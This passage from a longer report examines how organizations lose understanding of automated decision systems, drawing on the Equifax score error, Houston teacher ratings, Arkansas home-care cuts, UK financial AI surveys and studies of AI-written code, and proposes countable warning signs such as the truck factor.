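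According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state, the server returned "unexpected score values" and Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, five days after the change. Equifax partly fixed the problem on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April. The settlement does not specify whether an automatic check, an employee or a customer first spotted the problem. It is also unclear why the first repair took another fifteen days, during which lenders kept receiving wrong scores.

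Lenders learned of the error in May. An industry source told National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) that the affected attributes included the age of the oldest account and the number of inquiries within a month. The source said Equifax was not notifying consumers. A letter to Equifax from Senator Warren's office cited reports that one big bank had received wrong scores for 18 percent of its applicants, with an average change of 8 points.

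Published counts of the people affected vary widely because they measure different things. Equifax (2022) reported that just under 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more, and stressed that a shift did not necessarily change a lender's decision. The CFPB reported that 139,000 people's scores fell by at least 25 points and more than 600,000 people's by at least 10. If both counted the same population, more than half of the large shifts may have been upward. Upward errors helped applicants at first, but could have led lenders to approve loans they would otherwise have refused.

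Equifax failed to predict what the new code would do to the scores, but it could later reconstruct what had gone wrong. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) says that during 2022 the company compared the scores it had sent out with those the corrected code would have produced. Equifax could have found the problem earlier by scoring a sample of files with both the old and new versions before installing the new code.

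The Pennsylvania settlement requires Equifax to review and test code changes that it can reasonably expect to harm people's scores. That is sensible, but it leaves out changes that nobody expects to matter. Knight Capital's engineers, for example, did not expect their old trading function to matter. Comparing scores before and after every change to the server would cover unexpected problems too.

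Refusal notices did little to help people find the error. A lender that rejected the woman in the example might have given "length of credit history" as the reason. This would have accurately described a factor in her score, as Regulation B requires, but the length used in the score was wrong. If she had then ordered her credit report, it would have shown the correct dates, because the error did not affect the reports. Her lender had only the score and the attributes that Equifax supplied. Neither she nor the lender could have discovered the mistake without recalculating an attribute from the report, which few people would think to do.

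Equifax contested the lawsuits that followed. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Seeks Dismissal In 'Glitch' Lawsuit*, Equifax argued that the law treats credit scores differently from credit reports because a score expresses a professional judgement about a customer. Professional judgement is a fair description of the weight a model gives to an old late payment, but not of a server using the wrong date.

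The CFPB's order of January 2025 imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covered Equifax's poor handling of consumers' disputes (CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action, while denying that it had broken the law. The consumers' lawyers called it by far the largest class settlement under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, 2026). The settlement covers about 4 million people, because anyone qualifies if Equifax sent a third party a score or attribute that the error had changed, however slightly. The final approval hearing is set for 22 January 2027 (ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors*, 2026). If everyone claimed, each person would receive at most $25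 before deductions for legal fees and administration. Everyone who claims would get the same amount, even if the error lost them a mortgage.

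## Systems bought from vendors and code written by AI

A lender that received a wrong score from Equifax in 2022 was responsible for its refusals, but it could not see how Equifax had calculated the score. Many organizations similarly accept responsibility for decisions they have never understood when they buy a decision system or let an AI model write one for them.

When a school district dismisses a teacher or an agency cuts someone's home care, the law usually holds the district or agency responsible for the decision. A contract can require the vendor to explain results on request, which may be enough in practice, but only while the vendor is in business, willing to help and right about its own software. In Houston and Arkansas, people sued public bodies that relied on outside software and could not explain its results.

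### Houston's teacher ratings

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the software compared how much a teacher's students had improved on standardized tests with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty.

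If a teacher's students fall 5.97 points short of the average and the standard error is 3, her index is −1.99 and she is rated "below". If they fall 6.03 points short, her index is −2.01 and she is rated "well below", the lowest of five categories. The teachers' expert said there was no meaningful difference between two such scores, but the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

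The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. The district could not tell them whether their scores were correct. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not show them to the district or the teachers. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them, and that teachers could not recalculate their own scores. The union's expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, also failed to recalculate the scores.

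The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly. It told teachers that it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that this could change everyone else's results. One correction can affect every score because teachers are compared with the district average. In a simplified district with three teachers, if their students improve by 10, 20 and 30 points, the average is 20 and the teachers score −10, 0 and +10. If the 30 should have been 15, the average falls to 15 and the scores become −5, +5 and 0, so the second teacher moves above average even though her own students' results haven't changed. To check her score, she would need everybody's data as well as the formula.

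The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court ruled that this was unfair. Smith thought the teachers were in the same position, but he did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public agency makes important employment decisions with a secret algorithm that people cannot challenge, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

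The district won on the other claims. Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. A court can therefore accept a rough measure and still object that nobody outside the vendor can check the calculations. Smith allowed the due process claim to continue towards a trial, but he did not make a final ruling that the ratings were unconstitutional.

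The two sides settled in October 2017. Education Week (2017) reported that the district, like the teachers, could not see how the scores were calculated. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended the use of these scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

SAS presumably understood its model and withheld that knowledge. The district had agreed to those terms when it bought the scores, but it could at least have asked for an independent reviewer to check a sample in confidence. The expert could not reproduce a single score with access to only part of the code, which suggests that such a reviewer would need nearly full access.

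### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas pays for helpers who wash, dress and feed disabled people at home so they can stay out of nursing homes. For about 17 years, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours of help, according to a case summary by the legal research service midpage. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Nurses could no longer adjust the result.

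The state had a reason for the change. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says that federal officials approved the new program on the understanding that it would allocate hours with an objective tool. Nurses who rely on their own judgement may well give different hours to people with the same needs, but they can at least explain their choices.

An assessor told Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, that she would get only about four hours of help a day. When she protested, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me." Software had calculated the hours from the answers to a 286-question assessment. The exchange comes from a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. According to the same report, the algorithm's involvement became clear only when a lawyer, Kevin De Liban,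 began to investigate the cuts.

The lawsuit also revealed that the vendor that implemented the algorithm had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020). An official could have looked for this kind of error by entering the same person's answers twice, once with diabetes and once without, and asking a nurse whether the difference in hours made sense.

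Feldstein (2018) wrote in *Automating Medical Mayhem* that even the officials who had implemented the algorithm could not easily explain the cuts. This evidence is second-hand, because Feldstein was a doctor commenting on a magazine article. But it fits the rest of the case, since an agency that understood the calculation would probably have found the error before its opponents' lawyers did.

The courts ruled on narrower questions. In 2016 a federal judge found that the agency had not given people adequate notice of the change in method (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016)). Seven recipients then sued in state court in January 2017, saying the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*). The court temporarily blocked the cuts. The state's Supreme Court upheld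 that order in November, agreeing that the agency had probably failed to announce the new method properly when it adopted the rule.

In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the agency from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule. A week later he again ordered it to stop and told its lawyers to explain why he should not hold the agency in contempt. At the time, the program served about 8,800 people (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge*, 2018). A separate suit accused state officials of violating recipients' right to due process, and a federal appeals court later refused to dismiss it (Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*).

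These rulings did not require the agency to understand its algorithm. If it had published a proper notice, it could have adopted the same faulty calculation, although somebody might have spotted the fault during public consultation. The Houston decision goes further by requiring that the person affected, in this case a teacher, have a real chance to check the result. But a district could give her that chance without learning how the scores work, for instance by paying for her to hire an expert.

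### What UK financial firms say they understand

Surveys can include organizations that have never been sued, which court cases miss. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about their use of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports answers from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. The survey asked firms how well they understood the AI they used, whether they had built it or bought it. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46 percent said they had only "partial understanding" and 34 percent said they had "complete understanding". Firms mainly attributed the gaps to AI from other companies.

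In the same survey, 84 percent of the firms using AI said they had a person accountable for it, so many of them must have made someone responsible for systems that the firm did not fully understand. Although 81 percent used at least one method of explaining their models, with Shapley values among the most popular, most firms did not claim complete understanding.

The two regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the survey had 196 respondents, but only 105 completed the full version. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), 77 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems they had developed themselves, and 24 percent reported it for systems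 from vendors. For vendors' systems, 81 percent relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 118 firms | 196 firms, 105 of them for the full survey |
| What firms rated | All their AI together | In-house and vendors' systems separately |
| Reported understanding | 34% complete, 46% partial | Deep knowledge: 77% in-house, 24% vendors' |
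| Vendors' share of AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Vendors' share of the most important systems | 35% | 53% |

We can't conclude from these figures that understanding has risen or fallen. The regulators warned that the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed, and the questions about understanding were different too. A bank that knows its own models well and its vendor's models badly might have answered "partial" in 2024. It would now report deep knowledge of its own models but not of the vendor's, even if nothing at the bank had changed.

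The gap between 77 and 24 percent is more informative, because both figures come from one survey. This gap matters more as vendors supply a growing share of the systems that firms consider most important. Some reliance on vendors' assurances is reasonable, since no bank can fully examine everything it buys. The 24 and 81 percent add up to more than 100, so if the same firms answered both parts, some had deep knowledge and also used assurances. The worry is firms that have only assurances, and the published shares do not show exactly how many there are.

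Most firms do not yet let AI act freely. DIGIT reported that 80 percent of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Only 2 percent had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement, and no more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as trading, making payments or approving outcomes for customers. However, 46 percent had agents that could act within fixed rules. Fixed rules can be enough to decide a case, as they were in the Australian system that cancelled job seekers' payments.

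### When a vendor changes the system

A firm may examine a vendor's system carefully before buying it and later end up using a different one. Much of this software runs on the vendor's computers. The firm sends in an applicant's details and receives a score. If the vendor replaces the model, the firm has nothing to install or approve and the scores keep arriving in the same format, so the firm may not notice the change.

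Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 600 on a vendor's model. An applicant would have scored 610 on Monday, but the vendor updates the model on Tuesday and she scores 595 on Wednesday. The lender refuses her, although her file and the lender's rules have not changed. The lender's records show that it applied its cut-off correctly, but unless they also show which version of the model produced the score, its staff cannot reconstruct the decision. The lender tested the system before buying it, but those tests covered a version that is no longer in use.

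The vendor may not know about the change either, if its product depends on a general-purpose AI model that another company supplies and updates. In the 2024 survey, firms expected "embedded or 'hidden' models" to be among the risks that would grow most over the next three years.

A lender can detect such changes by sending the vendor the same few hundred old applications every week and checking whether the scores change. It can also insist on advance notice and the right to keep using the old version for a while, but the old version may lack security fixes or corrections of known errors.

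Firms' answers in the 2026 survey suggest that many would miss an update that a vendor did not announce. DIGIT reported that only around half of the firms that completed the full survey carried out ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reviewed their systems periodically. Just 105 firms completed it, so even if they were a random sample, the true shares could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. Wraight reported that 54 percent found it difficult to apply model risk management (the testing and independent review that banks use for quantitative models) to vendors' models. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and the survey does not show how often vendors' updates change decisions. UK firms are still responsible for checking what their vendors supply.

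### Do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

An organization that has AI write its software is better placed than Houston's school district because it has the code, but somebody still has to understand that code. If Naur was right that people gain this understanding by writing the program, an AI-written program may have nobody who understands it, even when it is new.

A few experiments have tested this on individuals. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues described earlier, people found somewhat fewer of the planted faults in code they had prompted an AI to write than in code they had written by hand.

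Shen and Tamkin found a larger gap in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them had to write two features with Trio, but only a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone knew a quiz would follow. The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding and correcting errors. The AI group finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

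How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who handed the work over to it generally scored below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written scored 65 percent or more. But these subgroups had only two to seven members, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or skilled.

In the 2025 study *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen had 18 graduate students add features to an existing program, sometimes with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and sometimes without it. With Copilot, the students worked faster and their code passed more tests, but they understood the program about equally well either way. This suggests that managers should not treat working code as evidence that its author understands the system. With so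 few participants, the study could have missed a moderate loss of understanding.

The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Shen and Tamkin tested what people had learned about an unfamiliar tool, while Qiao and colleagues tested how well people understood a program that somebody else had written, whether or not they used AI. On balance, people who let AI write code probably end up knowing less about that code, at least when the material is new to them. The size of the effect is uncertain. All three experiments used short tasks, and none followed a team that had to maintain its code for years.

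They also tested individuals, and one programmer's ignorance of the code matters little if colleagues know it. A bank has a problem if everyone who handled a module accepted the AI's code because the tests passed. The module's truck factor, the smallest number of departures that would leave most of its code without anyone who knows it, could then already be zero.

### AI as a reader of old code

AI can also help organizations understand old code. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Morgan Stanley had built a tool on OpenAI's models that turned old code into plain English specifications. According to the bank, the tool had reviewed nine million lines in about five months and saved its programmers 280,000 hours. Neither figure measures whether the specifications were correct.

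Diggs and colleagues examined correctness more directly in their 2024 paper *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*. They had language models write comments for a health records system in MUMPS, a language from the 1960s, and for programs in IBM mainframe assembly, which is very close to the machine's own instructions. Human reviewers judged most of the comments complete, readable, useful and free of invented content, though the models had more trouble with the assembly code. No automatic measure reliably predicted which comments were good, so a person still had to check them. AI models have improved a great deal since then and would probably do better now.

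This seriously challenges Naur's view that nobody can revive a dead program from its text. An AI model with access to the code of Knight Capital's router might well have noticed in minutes that the old trading function no longer counted the shares it had bought. It could also have answered a new employee's questions about code whose author had left. When people need to reconstruct how a program works, AI may therefore restore more understanding than it removes.

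AI models help less with justification. A model that read only the code behind Australia's job-seeker penalties could describe what the code did but could not show that the law had since changed. It could perhaps have pointed out the mismatch if someone had also given it the law and the policy guide and asked. If nobody recorded why a rule exists, a model can produce a plausible reason that no official had.

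It is also unclear whether an organization understands its system if its staff must ask an AI model every time they need to explain it. A model that answers accurately could serve much the same purpose as a manual, but a manual gives the same answer each time and somebody has approved it. Staff who rely on a model need to recognize a wrong answer, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the people who had worked with AI were weakest at finding errors. If staff regularly check the model's explanations against what the software does, rather than relying on another vendor's assurance, it seems reasonable to count the model as part of the organization's records.

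### How much a claim of understanding is worth

The UK surveys asked firms to rate their own understanding, but psychologists have good evidence that people are poor judges of this. In their 2002 paper *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's feeling that they understand how something works in much more detail than they do.

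In their basic experiment, Rozenblit and Keil taught participants to use a seven-point scale of understanding and had them rate how well they knew the workings of everyday things such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote full, step-by-step explanations of how a few of these work and rated themselves again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock. Ratings fell once people had tried to explain. The first group was only 16 Yale graduate students, but they found the same pattern in further groups.

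In their twelve studies, people were much more overconfident about explanations than about facts, procedures or the plots of films. People can tell fairly well whether they know the capital of a country, because they can either name it or not. An explanation has many layers, and knowing the top one can feel like knowing them all. A manager who knows that a model uses payment history and income may honestly report that she understands it, and not discover her mistake until an applicant asks what would have changed the result.

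This suggests that the shares of firms claiming complete understanding in 2024 (34 percent) and deep knowledge of their own systems in 2026 (77 percent) are probably too high. Firms also knew that their regulators would read the answers, which gave them a reason to sound competent. Their admissions of limited understanding are more believable, because few firms have a motive to tell a regulator that they know less about a vendor's system than they do.

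The experiments also suggest that some of the gap between in-house and vendors' systems, 77 versus 24 percent, could come from greater overconfidence about in-house systems. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion strongest for things with visible parts, because people mistake what they can see for what they know. Staff can open their own firm's code, whereas a vendor's model may be completely hidden. But experiments on objects such as zips are weak evidence about banks. A firm's answer may combine the views of several people who correct one another, or it may come from one compliance officer who underestimates what the engineers know.

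The regulators could find out by repeating the experiment in their next survey. They could ask a random selection of firms to explain in writing how one of their systems reached a particular decision before rating their understanding. If those firms rated themselves much lower than the rest did, the difference would roughly measure how far the others had overestimated their understanding.

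## Warning signs that can be counted

Because people tend to overrate their own understanding, an organization also needs evidence that does not depend on what its staff think they know. Its files often already contain some. At Knight Capital, somebody could have listed the functions that the firm had stopped using, and in the Robodebt years, somebody could have counted the lost appeals. Such counts are easy to repeat, but they are indirect and can only suggest that an organization has lost track of a system.

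### Ten indicators

Of the ten indicators in the table, researchers have tested only the truck factor on real projects. They tested it as a measure of who wrote the code and whether a project depends on those people, but not of whether an organization can explain its decisions. The other nine are proposals based on cases such as Knight Capital and Robodebt, and they have no tested thresholds.

| Indicator | What to count | Where the data are | What a bad value suggests |
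|---|---|---|---|
| Rules without a source | Share of business rules with no recorded law or policy behind them | Rule catalogue, policy guides | Staff cannot justify decisions made under these rules |
| Callable dead code | Functions that nobody uses but an input could still start | Program code, usage logs | Staff cannot predict everything the system might do |
| Emergency fixes | Share of changes that skipped the normal review | Change log | The documents describe an older version |
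| Truck factor | Departures that would leave most files without an expert | Version history, staff list | The knowledge depends on very few people |
| No named owner | Systems and known defects for which no current employee is responsible | System inventory, defect lists | Finding the answer is nobody's job |
| Unexplained balances | Value and age of positions or cases that no rule accounts for | Ledgers, case databases | The system is doing something that nobody has reconstructed |
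| Unread alerts | Share of error messages that nobody opens within a set time | Mail and monitoring logs | Staff do not know which messages matter |
| Time to explain one case | Staff hours from a question to a full answer, and the share never answered | Complaint and appeal files | Staff have to reverse engineer decisions |
| Lost appeals | Share lost or conceded on each ground, and how many of those the organization challenged | Tribunal and court decisions | The organization cannot justify a rule, or does not want a court to examine it |
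| Conflicting explanations | Share of decisions for which two offices give incompatible reasons | Letters, call notes, legal submissions | The knowledge is scattered, or somebody is withholding it |

These counts depend heavily on how an organization defines them. The share of rules without a source should cover only rules that can change somebody's outcome, not technical ones. Deloitte's ratings of the rules behind Australia's job-seeker penalties do not measure this share, because a rule with a recorded source could still be rated as falling short if the code did not match it. The share also does not show whether a source actually supports the rule. Robodebt's designers cited a section of the Social Security Act that they had misread, so a register of their rules would have listed a citation for income averaging.

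A search for dead code has to allow for functions that run rarely, such as a year-end routine that appears unused in June. Emergency fixes are sometimes the right response, for example to a security hole, so the number still undocumented a month later may be more informative than the total. Deloitte reported that emergency fixes were frequent in the job-seeker system but did not publish their share.

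The count of missing owners should include defects as well as systems. Deloitte reported that one of the employment department's bug lists contained several bugs with no clear owner or recorded solution. A second list rated bugs by priority and severity, but many remained unresolved. Staff said a shortage of money led them to postpone known defects unless they directly affected payments. Having an owner is only weak reassurance, however, because many UK firms have made someone accountable for AI that they do not fully understand.

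A count limited to official alerts would have missed Knight's 97 e-mails because, as WilmerHale noted, the firm had not designed them as alerts. The count should therefore cover every automatic message that reports an error. If staff ignore most of these messages, they may simply be getting too many. A balance in Knight's 33 Account was not alarming in itself, so the age of each unmatched item would have been more useful than the total. In a benefits system, the equivalent is a list of people who have stayed in a penalty period longer than the rules allow.

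The time needed to explain a case mainly measures how hard the decision is to reconstruct, not whether it was justified. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to explain quickly, but the debts were unlawful. Conflicting explanations are also an ambiguous warning sign, because comparing an applicant with two different but acceptable baselines can produce different main reasons for the same credit refusal.

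Managers can improve most of these numbers without anyone understanding the decisions any better. A team could spend an afternoon entering the title of the Act as the source for every rule, and a complaints office could answer faster by sending standard letters. The counts are therefore most trustworthy before anyone's pay or reputation depends on them.

### Calculating a truck factor

The truck factor is named after the question of how many team members a truck would have to hit before the project was in serious trouble. In 1994 a US government employee asked a similar question on the mailing list for the programming language Python. He had come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on one man, its creator Guido van Rossum.

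Code archives do not record what people know, so Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, used authorship as a substitute. Version-control software records who created each file and who changed it later. From these records they calculate each developer's degree of authorship (DOA) for each file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

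FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes she made to it, AC is the number other people made, and ln is the natural logarithm. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

Suppose Ana created a file and changed it five times, Ben changed it ten times and Carla changed it once. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 5 − 0.321 × ln(12), or about 4.41. Ben gets 4.31 and Carla 2.57. The algorithm divides each score by the highest one. It counts people as authors if the result is above 0.75 and their original score is at least 3.293. Ana and Ben are therefore authors, with results of 1 and 0.98, but Carla is not, because her result is 0.58.

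The algorithm then removes the person who is an author of the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half do. The truck factor is the number of people it has removed.

In an example system of ten files, Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, Carla of files 8 and 9, and Dev of file 10.

| Person removed | Files that still have an author | Share of files | Next step |
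|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1 to 10 | 100% | Remove Ana, who has six files |
| Ana | 5 to 10 | 60% | Remove Ben, who has four |
| Ben | 8, 9 and 10 | 30% | Stop, with a truck factor of 2 |

The formula doesn't account for whether authors still work at the organization. If Ana left two years ago, she still counts as an author of six files, and the algorithm still returns a truck factor of 2. An organization should remove former staff from the data before running the algorithm. In this example, only 60 percent of the files would then have an author, and Ben's departure alone would bring that share below half, so the truck factor would be 1.

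A single truck factor for the whole system also gives every file equal weight. Dev is the only author of file 10, which could be the one that stops people's payments. For automated decisions, a separate truck factor for the files behind each type of decision would make more sense.

The truck factor can change greatly depending on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out.

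### What happens when key developers leave

Avelino and colleagues calculated truck factors for 133 popular GitHub projects. About a third had a truck factor of 1 and another third had 2, while the Linux kernel had 57. They then surveyed the projects' developers. In 84 percent of the valid answers, developers at least partly agreed that the algorithm had found the main authors, but only 53 percent at least partly agreed that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that someone else could take over.

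Some developers objected that the method gave too much weight to people who had written a lot of code long ago and then moved on. One who worked on the Clojure language pointed out that even the author of old code has to approach it "with essentially fresh eyes". When asked what would soften the loss of a main author, developers mentioned documentation most often (36 answers, compared with 15 for an active community and 10 for automatic tests). These answers give some support to Naur's critics, although they are opinions and not evidence of what happened after people left.

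Other researchers have kept the algorithm but replaced its formula for expertise. *Knowledge Islands* (2024), which presents a tool for mapping who knows which files, reports that the original algorithm outperformed two others in a comparison and that a different measure of expertise later made it more accurate. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) uses the same modified version to study how AI-written code affects the results.

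The best evidence about departures comes from *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019). The study examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that 315 of them, or 16 percent, had at some point lost everyone in their truck factor group. Of these, 128 survived because at least one new main developer took over, usually just one. Fifty-nine percent of the departures happened in a project's first two years.

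A low truck factor weakly predicted such a loss. Projects with a truck factor of 1 made up 55 percent of the sample and accounted for 66 percent of the losses. Some difference is inevitable, since one person is more likely to leave than several people are to leave together.

The survival rate of 41 percent is hard to reconcile with Naur's claim that nobody can revive a program once its team has dissolved. But the study counted a project as surviving if a newcomer wrote enough code to become a main author, which she could have done without learning why the old code was as it was. Some of the projects that did not survive may have been finished or obsolete. The study also counted developers as gone after a year without changes, although its own check showed that 18 percent of main developers had at some point stopped for that long and then returned.

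None of these studies measured knowledge directly. In 2016, Rigby and colleagues also inferred it from similar authorship records to study how much knowledge organizations lose when developers leave. The results come mostly from public projects that anyone can join. A bank can hire a replacement for a departing developer, but it has no outside volunteers who have used its credit model for years and could take over.

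### Truck factors when AI writes the code

The truck factor assumes that people understand code they have written. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that AI has made this assumption invalid. When an AI agent writes a module and an employee accepts it, the version history may name her as the author whether she studied every line or none. Wheeler concludes that the truck factor and related measures are now invalid, and that no adjustment can fix them. For example, an organization could give less weight to changes that employees approved within seconds, but a slow approval does not show that an employee understood the code.

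He is right about the records, but he goes too far in calling the result meaningless. In his paper, he makes an argument and interprets other people's results, but he doesn't measure how authorship relates to understanding. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found more of the planted faults in code they had prompted an AI to write than in code they had never seen. People who work on AI-written code before accepting it seem to retain some knowledge of it, at least for a short time and when the program is short.

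A low truck factor is probably still worth investigating, because few people have even handled the code. A high one is no longer very reassuring, because people may be recorded as authors of code they never read. In the ten-file example, suppose Ben, Carla and Dev accepted files 7 to 10 from an AI without reading them, and Ana has left. Then only files 5 and 6 have an author who knows them, so the truck factor is already zero, although the version history suggests it is 1.

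Wheeler predicts that teams with a healthy truck factor but little comprehension of their system will struggle to resolve incidents, and that the truck factor will not predict these difficulties. His proposed test requires a measure of comprehension for a whole team and system, which he says does not exist yet.

### What lost appeals can show

Appeals are useful because people outside the organization decide them, but the overall share lost is hard to interpret. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reported on appeals against Centrelink, the agency that collected Robodebt's debts. The tribunal had set aside the agency's decision in 960 of the 2,699 appeals lodged between March 2016 and March 2017, about 36 percent. These appeals covered welfare debts in general, not only Robodebt's, and without figures for earlier years, a reader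 could not tell whether 36 percent was unusual.

Sorting the decisions by the reason for the loss gives a much clearer signal. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the inquiry's finding that the tribunal rejected income averaging in 424 cases, which is close to Kyrou's count. The department did not complete a challenge to any of them. An organization would normally appeal at least one such loss if it believed its method was lawful, or change the method if it accepted the tribunal's reasoning. Doing neither after hundreds of losses is a strong warning sign, whatever the reason.

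The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judgment that makes the same point. The judge wrote that the government could have avoided the distress by heeding the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them to a court if it disagreed.

Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, told the inquiry that the branch's 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, The New Daily reported. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The count requires only one employee to read each decision and record who won, on what ground, and what the department did next. Even a random sample of 200 decisions would probably have revealed a ground on which the department kept losing, if enough of the cases concerned averaging.

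### Would the signs have appeared in time?

The table applies the indicators to the earlier cases. "Harm" means the first wrong trades, debts, penalties, scores or ratings. The dates come from the events already described.

| Case | Sign | When somebody could have seen it | Time before the harm began | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Callable dead code | From 2003 | About nine years | Only to an examiner with access to the servers |
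| Knight Capital | Unread alerts | About 8:01 on 1 August 2012 | About 90 minutes | No |
| Knight Capital | Unexplained balance | After the market opened | None | No |
| Two Sigma | None of the ten, on the published facts | – | – | – |
| Robodebt | Conflicting explanations of its legal basis | February 2017 | None, but 33 months before the government stopped relying on averaging alone | Yes, to the Ombudsman |
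| Robodebt | Lost appeals left unchallenged | From March 2017 | None, but 32 months before the same date | Totals yes, reasons mostly no |
| Job-seeker penalties | Rules without a source | July 2018 | Almost four years before the unlawful cancellations | No |
| Job-seeker penalties | People kept too long in the Penalty Zone | April 2020 at the latest | None, but over three years before the repair | Only to someone who counted her own days |
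| Equifax | None of the ten before the code change | – | – | – |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Conflicting explanations | When the firm disclosed a good score | None | Yes, to the customer and the court |
| Houston teachers | Nobody could explain a score | From 2011 | None, but about three years before the lawsuit | Yes, to a teacher who asked |
| Arkansas home care | Nobody could explain the hours | From January 2016 | None, but about a year before the state lawsuit | Yes, to a recipient who asked |

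Only three signs would have appeared before any harm, and all three were inside the organization. Outsiders learned mostly from disputes, which start after a decision has hurt somebody. In most of these cases, then, counting the signs would have shortened the harm but not prevented it. That could still have mattered a great deal in Robodebt, for example, which raised debts against many more people after March 2017.

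Outsiders could see less of Robodebt's record than they should have. The government kept the most informative warning sign out of view by not appealing decisions against it, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains.

An early sign would not necessarily have led anyone to the fault. In 2018 the job-seeker system probably had many rules with no recorded source, and automatic cancellation was still lawful. A high count of such rules that year could have persuaded the department to build a register, which might then have caught the change from "must" to "may". The count could not have identified the rule that would become unlawful four years later. A list of callable dead code at Knight would have included Power Peg, but someone would still have had to test Power Peg to discover that it could not stop.

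The table omits the truck factor, missing owners and emergency fixes because nobody has published dated counts for these cases. Deloitte described defects without owners and frequent emergency fixes, but did not say how common they were in any year. The SEC did not report how many people at Knight knew the router.

The table makes the indicators look more informative than they are. Most of them were chosen with these cases in mind, and it is easy to find signs that fit a failure that investigators have already explained. The table also leaves out organizations that had the same signs but did not fail. Many old systems contain dead code that never runs again, and most offices have automatic e-mails that nobody reads. Judging whether a sign is informative requires knowing how often it appears in systems that people understand well.

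### False alarms

Suppose an industry runs 10,000 automated systems and no longer understands 500 of them, or 5 percent. If a warning sign appears in 80 percent of those 500 systems and 20 percent of the other 9,500, it flags 400 systems correctly and 1,900 incorrectly. Only about 17 percent of the 2,300 flagged systems are ones the industry no longer understands. The sign is four times as common in those systems, but there are so many more systems the industry still understands that most of the flags are false alarms.

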